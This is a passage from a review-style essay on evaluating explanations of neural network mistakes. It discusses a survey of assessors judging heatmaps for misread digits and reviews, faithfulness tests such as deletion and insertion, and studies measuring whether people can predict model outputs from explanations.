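For question 2, k is 23 and n is 29, so P is (23 × 22 + 6 × 5) / (29 × 28), or 0.66. For question 5, where 15 assessors chose the heatmap and 14 did not, P is 0.48. For question 9, where one assessor chose it, P is 0.93. The average over all ten digits is 0.659.

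Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The assessors chose Integrated Gradients in 30% of their answers. Two people who chose it at that rate without looking at the digits would both choose it 9% of the time and both pass over it 49% of the time, so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.659 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.19$$

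For "none", the average agreement is 0.560 and the chance level is 0.533, which gives a kappa of 0.06. The same calculation gives 0.03 for the feature map and 0.01 for LIME. Researchers often describe values up to 0.2 as slight agreement. For comparison, the ten annotators who rated neuron-based explanations in the 2024 study reached an alpha of 0.53.

Most of the agreement comes from question 2. Without that question, kappa falls to 0.08 for Integrated Gradients and to zero for "none".

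The 37% therefore does not mean that 37% of the digit failures lacked a good explanation. Outside question 2, it made almost no difference which digit the assessors were looking at. If each assessor had had the same 41% probability of rejecting everything for each of the other nine digits, the number of rejections per digit would usually have been between 7 and 17. The actual numbers ran from 8 to 17. Even the result for question 9 could be the high end of ordinary variation. Zohdinasab and colleagues call for new techniques to cover the "mis-explained cases", but it is hard to tell from their survey which cases those are.

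The published totals also don't show whose rejections make up the 37%. A few strict assessors may have rejected nearly everything they saw, or most assessors may have rejected about a third. If a few people were responsible, it would be useful to know what they expected from an explanation.

Integrated Gradients' lead on digits is fragile for a similar reason, because 23 of its 87 selections came from question 2, which showed a five. On the other nine digits, assessors chose it 64 times, the feature map 66 times and LIME 59 times. An engineer who chose Integrated Gradients for image failures because of its 30% share would be relying on the result for one digit.

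Zohdinasab and colleagues saw more consensus about the reviews, since more than half of the assessors chose the same explanation for eight reviews but only two digits. The kappa values provide little support for this. With 19 assessors per question, kappa for the reviews is 0.14 for Integrated Gradients, 0.14 for the feature map, 0.05 for LIME and 0.10 for "none". The majorities arose because assessors often chose Integrated Gradients across the reviews. They agreed slightly less about which reviews it explained well than about which digits it explained well.

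The percentages still describe how these researchers answered, even though agreement was low. But 290 answers from 29 people about ten digits provide much less information than 290 separate opinions about 290 failures would, and another group of assessors might well have ranked the techniques differently.

### Why the digits did worse than the reviews

Zohdinasab and colleagues give an example of what made the reviews easier. Review question 8 contained the word "stupid" and more negative words than positive ones. Fourteen assessors chose Integrated Gradients, twelve chose LIME, eleven chose the feature map and only one rejected every explanation. Anyone who reads English knows that "stupid" is negative and can see how it might mislead a program that judges sentiment. With the digits, a viewer has to combine a bright pixel at the edge of a stroke with others into a shape before it means anything.

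Other studies also suggest that marking parts of the input works better for text than for images. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to compare styles of explanation for models that handle images, text, audio and sensor data. The crowdworkers preferred explanation by example in every domain except the sentiment of text, where they preferred the words marked by LIME. However, they were judging explanations of model decisions in general, and people can prefer one style of explanation without finding the cause it gives plausible. LIME came last for the film reviews in the 2023 survey, so the two studies agree that marking words suits text but differ on how well LIME does it. Marking longer pieces of text may work better than marking single words. In *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, the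 researchers rated SHAP, another technique that credits parts of the input, above LIME, partly because they found that it captured fragments of sentences.

The meaning of a word can also distort how people read an explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) randomly coloured the words in 150 sentences from online reviews and showed them to 50 crowdworkers, presenting the colours as each word's importance to a model. The crowdworkers rated how important a word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The intensity of the colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But the crowdworkers also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, whatever their colour. One crowdworker rated a red full stop only 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

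Schuff and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly answer an easier question, which is what would matter to them if they were judging the sentence. The evidence for an effect of sentiment is limited, because the effect was not significant when they repeated the experiment with real Integrated Gradients scores. If the assessors in the 2023 survey also partly answered the easier question, some of their 125 endorsements of Integrated Gradients reflect their own reading of the reviews. That would make the explanations of reviews look better than those of digits without making them more informative about the network.

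The wording of the question probably contributed too. Assessors who knew that the network had misclassified a positive review as negative could look for negative words. The question about digits left nine possible wrong answers, so assessors had to guess which digit the network had predicted before they could judge an explanation of the error. Two assessors with different guesses would expect different pixels to be marked, which may be one reason for the low agreement. Question 2 may have gone so well because its 5 looks so much like a 9, which made the error easy to guess.

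Other studies of image mistakes treated the wrong label differently. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) had workers guess the wrong label from five options. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) showed it to participants. One of its examples is a 6 that the network had read as a 0, shown alongside training images of zeros that look like sixes. A participant who sees those images knows what the error was and can judge whether the resemblance explains it.

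The display also differed, with overlays on the digits and bar charts for the reviews. Schuff and colleagues found that the display affects how people read explanations of text. When words were coloured, their length influenced their ratings, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Bar charts removed this influence, but most of the other distortions remained. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length with Wikipedia sentences and a different technique. Neither study compared bar charts with heatmaps of images, so they show only that the choice of display can matter.

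Differences in display cannot explain the whole gap, though. The feature map consisted of three values in both surveys, yet its share rose from 24% for digits to 39% for reviews, probably because of what the values measured. A surplus of negative words is an obvious reason to label a review negative, but few people would know what slope is normal for a 5, or which digit an unusual slope would make it resemble.

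Unfamiliarity with digits is an unlikely cause. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a network's readings of MNIST digits and of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The participants took longer with the Kannada digits and found it harder to tell correct readings from incorrect ones. The software engineering researchers had read Western digits since childhood, which should have made the digit survey easier for them. However, Ford and Keane describe the grouping of familiar shapes as mainly subconscious, and people who recognise a 5 without analysing it may find it hard to judge which of its pixels matter.

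The strange digits and possible labelling errors would also have pushed the results in this direction. The two surveys differ in all these ways at once, so the counts cannot show how much each difference contributed, or whether explanations of images are generally less understandable than explanations of text.

### What the survey leaves out

Zohdinasab and colleagues did not measure whether any of the explanations were faithful. In question 2, the heatmap would have received the same 23 votes whether the network misread the five mainly because of the loop or because of something else, such as the thickness of a stroke.

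The survey also had no control, such as a heatmap with random pixels marked, so the percentages have no baseline. LIME's 22% for digits would be a modest success if 5% of assessors would have chosen a random heatmap, but barely better than random if 20% would have.

Ford and colleagues had used a control with misread MNIST digits three years earlier. In their first experiment, 165 people rated how correct the network's answers were, from 1 to 5. Some saw the three training images that explained the network's answer, and others saw three unrelated digits. The average rating for wrong answers was 1.82 with the real explanations and 1.62 with the unrelated digits. In a second experiment, with 184 people, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Comparing the ratings showed that the real explanations made the errors look only slightly more correct than unrelated digits did.

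In the first of Ford and colleagues' experiments, people became more lenient towards mistakes as they saw more of them. The average rating for wrong answers rose from 1.23 when 3% of the examples were errors to 1.99 when 60% were. The assessors in the 2023 survey saw only mistakes, ten in a row, so an engineer who meets one failure among hundreds of correct outputs may judge its explanation differently. This is only a reason for caution, because Ford and colleagues asked whether the label was correct, not whether a cause was plausible.

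The first author's later doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024), which reprints the survey, did include a random comparison, though for another purpose. Crowdworkers saw two groups of images, one from a single cell of an automatically generated feature map and the other selected at random from different cells. For digits, 78% of answers identified the single-cell group as more cohesive, and 4% identified the random group. The comparison shows that people can see what the images in a cell have in common, but not that the common feature made the network fail. The thesis describes the result as grouping failures in a way "that is understandable to humans", but the survey measured understandability differently.

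Finally, nobody knew why the network had misread the ten fives. The failures arose from ordinary training rather than a planted cause, so nobody could mark an assessor's choice right or wrong. Some of the 108 rejections may have been sound judgements about misleading heatmaps, while others may have dismissed accurate ones. Zohdinasab and colleagues' discussion of threats to validity covers the choice of features, settings, datasets and techniques, and the randomness in some of the methods, but none of these gaps.

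The researchers can fairly reply that they set out to measure understandability, defined it as whether assessors see a plausible cause, and asked a question that fits this definition. They did not report the selections as evidence that the explanations were true. The missing controls also do little to weaken their main finding about digits, which is negative. If some assessors would have chosen a random heatmap, the selections overstate how convincing the real ones were, and the true result for digits is, if anything, worse than the published one.

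The reply is less convincing for the favourable findings. The conclusion that the techniques produce understandable explanations for text is based on assessors' endorsements, but assessors might also have endorsed a random bar chart containing the word "stupid". Zohdinasab and colleagues also go beyond understandability in one passage, where they write that in several instances the explanations give hints about the properties of the inputs "that make the DNN [deep neural network] misbehave". The assessors' choices cannot support this claim about what caused the failures.

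## The case for testing faithfulness before plausibility

The 2023 survey did not establish whether the closed loop had caused the network to misread the 5, though a rough check would have taken little work. An engineer could have blacked out the strokes the heatmap marked, run the network again and seen how far the score for the wrong digit fell. Some researchers hold that a check like this should come before any survey, because a false explanation does more damage when people believe it than when they reject it.

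Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separates descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or expectations. Persuasion in this sense includes harmless simplification, such as cutting a 40-level decision tree to 10 levels so people can read it.

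Ranking explanation methods by how people respond to them can reward unfaithful explanations. Herman points to studies in which users better understood and trusted models that matched their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a method can earn higher ratings by describing the model less faithfully and matching the users' mistake. Researchers then publish and imitate the top-rated methods, which spreads the bias. Herman proposes building the most faithful explanation first, testing it by computation, and simplifying it for readers as a separate step, so that researchers control how much accuracy they give up. The 2017 paper has no experiments, so its warning about user studies was a prediction.

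Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used, which they say may be the "worst-case scenario". The stakes are usually lower in debugging, but an engineer who believes an unfaithful heatmap may still spend a week collecting the wrong training images.

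They derive two rules for testing faithfulness. Researchers should not ask people to judge it, because anyone who could see that an explanation was true would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also should not compare explanations with answers people have marked as correct, because an explanation has to work for both right and wrong predictions. The second rule matters most for misbehaviours, where the model may not have used the object that an annotator would outline.

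In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to be plausible is built to justify it. They imagine a film review whose writer enjoyed a history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was short. One part of the model selects words from the review, and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. The first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also learned to imitate the reasons people give, and people avoid giving that one. It therefore selects "disappointed" instead, and the reader sees an innocent mistake about one word rather than the prejudice behind it.

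Another, simpler argument does not depend on anyone being misled. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that what people know about a picture is independent of the model. Suppose two classifiers label the same husky as a wolf, one because of the snow and the other because of the muzzle. An assessor's expectations are the same in both cases, so a test based on them will favour the same heatmap for both classifiers, even though it is false for at least one of them.

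### Deletion and insertion

The commonest tests that need no people are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018. Suppose the husky photograph has four regions: the snow, the muzzle and ears, the body, and a fence post. The classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.90. One heatmap ranks the regions in that order, and another puts the muzzle and ears first and the snow last. Deletion removes the regions one at a time, starting with the most important according to the heatmap, and records the wolf score after each step. With invented numbers, the result might be:

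| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Snow first** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| **Muzzle and ears first** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The area summarises how quickly the score falls. For the first heatmap it is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + \tfrac{0.10}{2}\right) \approx 0.26$$

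A smaller area is better because removing the regions that mattered should make the score drop early. Insertion starts from an empty picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area is better. Here the areas would be 0.74 for the first heatmap and 0.34 for the second.

The two tests have to agree in this example because each region adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is in the picture. The two areas for any heatmap therefore add up to the same total, here 1.00. Jacovi and Goldberg call the idea that parts of an input contribute independently the linearity assumption, but they do not endorse it. Wang and Wang note that it holds only for additive models, which deep networks are not. Both tests also assume that removing a region takes away information without adding any.

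*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images of hand signs. Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from the activity in a late layer of the network, weighted by its effect on the class score, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of it. The Grad-CAM++ heatmaps were compact and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM heatmaps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond. But Grad-CAM did better on both the deletion and insertion tests, and clearly better than a random control. Without these tests, an assessor choosing by eye could easily have picked the tidier but less faithful Grad-CAM++ heatmaps.

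### Overlap with a known region

Localisation tests measure whether a heatmap marks the right place. In the pointing game, for example, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls inside a region that someone has annotated. This tests faithfulness only if the network uses that region. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) explains that annotations record where an object is, not what evidence a model relied on. If a classifier uses the background, a faithful heatmap will highlight the background and lose points.

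Wang and Wang showed that a faithful explanation can fail a plausibility test. They trained a simple linear model on MNIST digits. In such a model, each pixel's exact contribution to a digit's score is its value times its weight, so an explanation that lists these contributions is faithful by construction. This explanation scored 100% on the pointing game. They then changed the weights for the top-left corner pixel so that it contributed most to every digit's score. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation was still exact, but its pointing-game score fell to 0%.

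A planted cause, such as the snow behind the wolves, avoids this problem because the researchers know which region matters. They still have to confirm that the network learned to use it.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced another test in 2018. The researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, usually starting with the layers nearest the output, and produces the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks the same, it cannot have depended on what those layers had learned.

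In the sign-language study, randomising the final layers turned the heatmaps into a nearly uniform field with no relation to the hand, which is the desired result. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the classifier's output layer and found that heatmaps from some other methods barely changed. These methods analyse only the activity inside the network and ignore how it affects the score for a particular label. Such a heatmap can outline the object clearly, but it would be the same whether the network labelled the animal a husky or a wolf.

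The test assumes that scrambling a network's weights changes how it computes its output. That is a safe assumption, but the test can only rule heatmaps out, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

### Do faithfulness scores agree with human gaze?

Some researchers compare heatmaps with records of where people look, and a few treat the match as a measure of faithfulness. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, use eye-tracking data "as ground truth" and describe similarity to gaze as "fidelity". They trained the networks on labels alone, so the comparison fairly tests whether networks learn to rely on the parts of an image that people look at. But a poor match could mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the network uses something people ignore, and there is no way to tell which from the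 score.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, scored the same heatmaps for both faithfulness and plausibility. They compared seven explanation methods, including two of their own (RFEM and RFEM-Class), on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. One of their datasets pairs photographs of Mexican buildings with recordings of where people looked as they identified the architectural style. The table orders the methods by how closely their heatmaps matched people's gaze on these photographs.

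| Method | Similarity to gaze (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.667 | 0.282 | 0.878 |
| RFEM | 0.661 | 0.323 | 0.867 |
| SAW | 0.655 | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.647 | 0.345 | 0.848 |
| Gradient × Relevance | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.867 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.567 | 0.414 | 0.820 |
| AttnLRP | 0.551 | 0.315 | 0.552 |

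The rankings agree in part. RFEM-Class comes first on all three measures, and the rank correlation with gaze is about 0.85 for insertion and 0.54 for deletion. Both figures are imprecise because there are only seven methods and many of them score close together. AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network, matches gaze least well and comes last on insertion. But it is third on deletion and a close second on another faithfulness measure, which compares removing the most important patches first with removing the least important first. Ayyar and colleagues describe its heatmaps as checkerboards that are hard to interpret. Choosing methods by their match with gaze would have ruled out AttnLRP, perhaps wrongly.

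Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, 2023) came closer to testing Herman's prediction. They adjusted an explanation method to make its heatmaps as similar as possible to human attention maps, then measured faithfulness by deletion and insertion. For image classifiers, the heatmaps became more plausible but less faithful, as Herman had feared. For object detectors, which locate things such as cars in a street scene, both qualities improved. The standard heatmaps for detectors were noisy and scored lower on faithfulness than human attention maps.

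*GLIMPSE* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. Over the top 30% of patches, human attention maps scored 0.589 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.723 for the model's raw attention weights. A map of where people look can therefore be a good guess at what a model uses, at least when both need the same object. The guess is least reliable when the model does something unexpected, as it often does when it misbehaves. *GLIMPSE* also warns that comparing explanations with human gaze can penalise one that correctly follows a model's hallucination. Liu and colleagues' classifiers were right on about nine images in ten, so their averages mostly reflect correct predictions rather than mistakes.

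### Removed pixels make strange pictures

Critics of deletion object that a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the picture has become strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of a model that looks for security flaws in program code. Removing the 20% of words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72%, while removing a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Wang and Wang found a similar pattern with photographs, where masking random pixels at first reduced the score faster than masking pixels according to Grad-CAM. Masking scattered pixels leaves a speckled image, and the speckle itself lowers the score. When they masked random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM had marked, the score fell faster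 than with either approach alone, which suggests that the location and the speckle both contributed.

Better ways of removing pixels partly solve this problem. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which tests heatmaps for breast scans, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.347 when black patches replaced the removed ones, barely better than 0.355 for a random order. When the researchers instead made the transformer ignore the removed patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The heatmaps were the same, but their scores were now easy to distinguish from random ones. This technique works only for transformers. For other networks, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, describe filling the gaps with values that fit the remaining pixels, which keeps the picture realistic, though they used a fixed value because it was simpler. Wang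 and Wang add that nobody has shown any replacement to be free of information.

He and colleagues test heatmaps without removing anything. They train a network to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern appears in the image, and save copies of the network as it learns. A faithful heatmap should cover more of the pattern as the network comes to rely on it. In one example, the coverage of a plain gradient heatmap had a correlation of 0.979 with the network's learning, compared with 0.607 for LIME. Every method seemed to fail the older tests on complex data, but some, including Integrated Gradients, did well on the new ones. However, a method that finds a planted pattern may still miss a diffuse, natural cause.

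Any deletion result should at least be compared with random deletion. Handwritten digits may be easier to test this way than photographs, since the network's inputs are normally black wherever there is no stroke. But replacing pixels with black also favours Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, because the test and the method then both use black to represent missing pixels.

### The tests disagree with one another

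If faithfulness tests contradict each other, passing one may be only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that deletion, insertion and two related tests rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap that can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Suppose there is snow on both sides of the husky and either patch alone is enough for a wolf score of 0.90, while without snow the score is 0.10. A heatmap ranks the left patch first and the right patch last. On insertion it gets the best possible area, 0.80, because the left patch is sufficient to restore the full score. On deletion it also gets 0.80, which is the worst possible area, because the left patch isn't necessary for the error and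 the score doesn't drop until the right patch is removed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can each rate opposite explanations of the same output highest. They argue that the explanation's purpose should settle the choices that "faithful" leaves open, including what the explanation claims about the model and which altered inputs bear on that claim. An engineer needs deletion to find out whether removing the snow would have prevented the error, but something closer to insertion to find out whether snow would cause the same error in other photographs. This reply works well for the two patches of snow, but it doesn't excuse Fake-CAM, because a measure is faulty if an absurd heatmap scores best on it.

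### A faithful heatmap may tell a person nothing

Jacovi and Goldberg themselves concede that faithfulness is not enough. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they examine models that select some words from a text and classify it from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation, since the classifier saw nothing else. But the positions of the words can also signal the decision, for example if selecting words near the beginning means "positive" and selecting words near the end means "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by trying to predict the models' decisions from the positions alone. For one model that classified film reviews, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the model used the positions, but a reader who looked only at the words could have missed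 how it worked.

The altered digit model has a related weakness. Its explanation correctly showed that the corner pixel added most to the score for a 7. But the pixel added just as much to the other nine scores, so it did not affect the model's choice of 7. Elisha and colleagues criticise existing faithfulness measures for mostly neglecting such comparisons between labels.

Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations that are faithful and mean what people take them to mean, rather than more plausible ones, so that users can judge whether the model's reasons were good. Ayyar and colleagues disagree, and consider plausibility as important as faithfulness. For debugging, which property is tested first matters more than which is more important. A false heatmap that an engineer believes is worse than one they cannot understand, because it gives them no reason to look elsewhere. That supports using faithfulness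 tests to screen explanations before people see them, but the scores cannot be used to pick out the most helpful ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) finds that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score are all poor predictors of how much heatmaps helped people in practice.

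## The case for measuring what people can do with an explanation

*Sparks of Explainability* could compare faithfulness scores with helpfulness only because it measured helpfulness directly, by giving people a task instead of asking for their opinion of the heatmaps. The task treats understanding as an ability. An engineer who understands why a network misreads some fives should be able to predict which other fives it will misread, or describe the rule it follows. Choosing between models is another such ability. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that answers questions about heatmaps, partly by checking whether users could pick the best classifier from the explanations alone. All these tasks have right answers, so researchers can score people's responses.

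The thesis draws on experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which holds that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts correct prediction as evidence of understanding but says that no single ability captures all of it.

### Forward simulation

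In forward simulation, a person uses an explanation to predict the model's output. The score is the share of predictions that match the output, whether or not the output is correct. If the network reads a 5 as a 9, the participant earns the point by answering "9". In the study by González and colleagues, people did forward simulation when they guessed a reading-comprehension model's answers from highlighted words.

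Researchers have to hide the model's output during the test, or participants could copy it. An explanation can also give the output away. If a method always highlighted the left edge of the picture for one class and the right edge for the other, participants would soon predict perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues therefore had participants study pictures with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predict the outputs for new pictures without heatmaps. This measures what people have learned about the model in general, which is not quite what an engineer needs when looking at one misread digit and its heatmap.

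People can also learn a good deal from the pictures and outputs alone, so a raw score means little without a comparison. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who studied explanations by the accuracy of people who did not:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for a new picture x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied the same examples without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. In one of their experiments, people who had studied five pictures with Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 77.6% of outputs correctly, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen no heatmaps, which gives a score of 1.39.

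### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

With a real network, nobody knows exactly how correct a heatmap is. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating both the data and the classifier. Participants saw line graphs, each 200 points long. Each line wandered at random, and the researchers had added a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) somewhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one did not stand out. The simulated AI classified each graph by the added feature alone and never made a mistake.

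A heatmap marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. The fully correct version was centred on the added feature. For the other versions, the researchers slid the heatmap sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature, without changing its overall appearance. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where the feature was, so participants had to look at the line to see whether the feature was a peak or a valley.

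The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one version. They made 20 training predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy at test | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right rule |
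|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was 0.146 lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but only 0.019 lower at 55% than at 70%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap reduce accuracy only slightly.

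The flat stretch may have occurred simply because accuracy at 70% correctness was already within 0.044 of guessing and had almost no room to fall. The researchers had decided in advance to look for drops of at least 0.10, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, which would have required people to do worse than chance.

The result for the step from 100% to 85% heatmap correctness was inconclusive. The share of correct answers fell by an estimated 0.066, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. The data therefore fit both no loss and a loss of about three correct answers in 20, so they don't show that a heatmap can be 15% wrong without doing harm. The step from 85% to 70% had a similar estimated drop, 0.081, but it was statistically significant. A steady decline from 100% to 70% would fit these results about as well as a threshold.

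Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

The harm probably occurred during training, when participants had to discover the rule. The less correct heatmaps also marked an irrelevant stretch of line, and only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance at that stage. A heatmap with 70% overlap still covered most of the peak or valley, which should have been enough for someone who already knew the rule. Because each person saw the same level of correctness throughout, the experiment cannot separate the heatmaps' effect on learning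 the rule from their effect on applying it. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. With fully correct heatmaps, 14 participants named the right rule, and 12 of them were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine named a wrong rule and two named none. Some of these 11 may have learned to recognise a pattern they couldn't put into words, and Baer and colleagues warn that short written answers are hard to classify. Naming the right cause matters more in debugging than it did in this experiment, because an engineer who predicts failures well but names the wrong cause will still choose the wrong fix.

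### What heatmaps taught people about images

Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap techniques on photographs, using three scenarios and 1,150 crowdworkers. One scenario used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. Another used a classifier that separates two families of leaves by details such as their veins, which few laypeople would know to look for. The last used an ordinary, highly accurate network and two species it often confused, the kit fox and the red fox. Half of the fox pictures were ones the network had mislabelled.

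Each person saw only one kind of heatmap, or none, and took a short test after every five training pictures, for three tests in total. The table shows the overall utility scores, with those significantly better than no explanation in bold.

| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| **Occlusion** (covers one patch at a time) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
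| **SmoothGrad** (averages gradients over noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| **Plain gradients** | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| **Gradient × input** | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| **Control map that ignores the classifier** | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps helped people discover the bias towards the background in the wolf scenario and, to a lesser extent, the strategy for classifying leaves. No technique helped in the fox scenario, which was closest to an engineer's problem of explaining the mistakes of an otherwise good network. Grad-CAM, the most useful technique for the wolves, scored lowest on the foxes.

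The control map marked visually striking areas regardless of what the classifier did. Colin and colleagues conclude from its low scores that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and the 2024 review *How explainable AI affects human performance* repeats this conclusion. The evidence is weak, because the control map scored only slightly below 1 in two scenarios and slightly above 1 in the leaves scenario.

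Colin and colleagues also found that techniques with better deletion scores were not more useful. Some of the least useful techniques for wolves and leaves had among the best deletion scores. Baer and colleagues object that the techniques also differed in how complex their heatmaps looked, and that such comparisons often involve only small differences in faithfulness. The two studies are compatible. Moving a heatmap well away from the true feature makes it much less useful, but a technique's small lead on a deletion test is no reason to expect people to learn more from it.

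### Where, but not what

Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps failed for the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what about it mattered. Knowing the location is enough to expose a classifier that relies on snow instead of the animal, but not to tell two species of fox apart when the heatmap marks the ears of both. To test this, they compared the regions that each technique marked in the two classes, using a standard measure of how similar two image patches look to people. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions were very alike for every technique.

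This account also fits Baer and colleagues' experiment, in which more than half of the people shown the best heatmaps made fewer than 16 correct predictions, even though those heatmaps showed exactly where to look. But the comparison of regions covers only three pairs of classes. It could also matter that the wolf classifier followed one simple rule, whereas an ordinary network's mistakes on foxes may have many causes, leaving no single rule for people to learn. *Sparks of Explainability* also considers whether the problem is partly that networks do not reason as people do, and describes attempts to train them to rely on the same features as people.

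Other experiments found similar limits. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports that heatmaps helped people notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowdworkers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

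If heatmaps fall short because they show where the important features are but not what they are, explanations that name or illustrate those features should do better. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that heatmaps usually did worse than other kinds of explanation, with exceptions that depended heavily on the task.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds visual concepts, such as a yellow beak, marks where each one appears and estimates how much it contributed to the label. In a test of whether people could recognise the concepts, 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidates, each illustrated with sample images. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. Participants could select up to three candidates,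 so the success rate from guessing may be higher than one in five.

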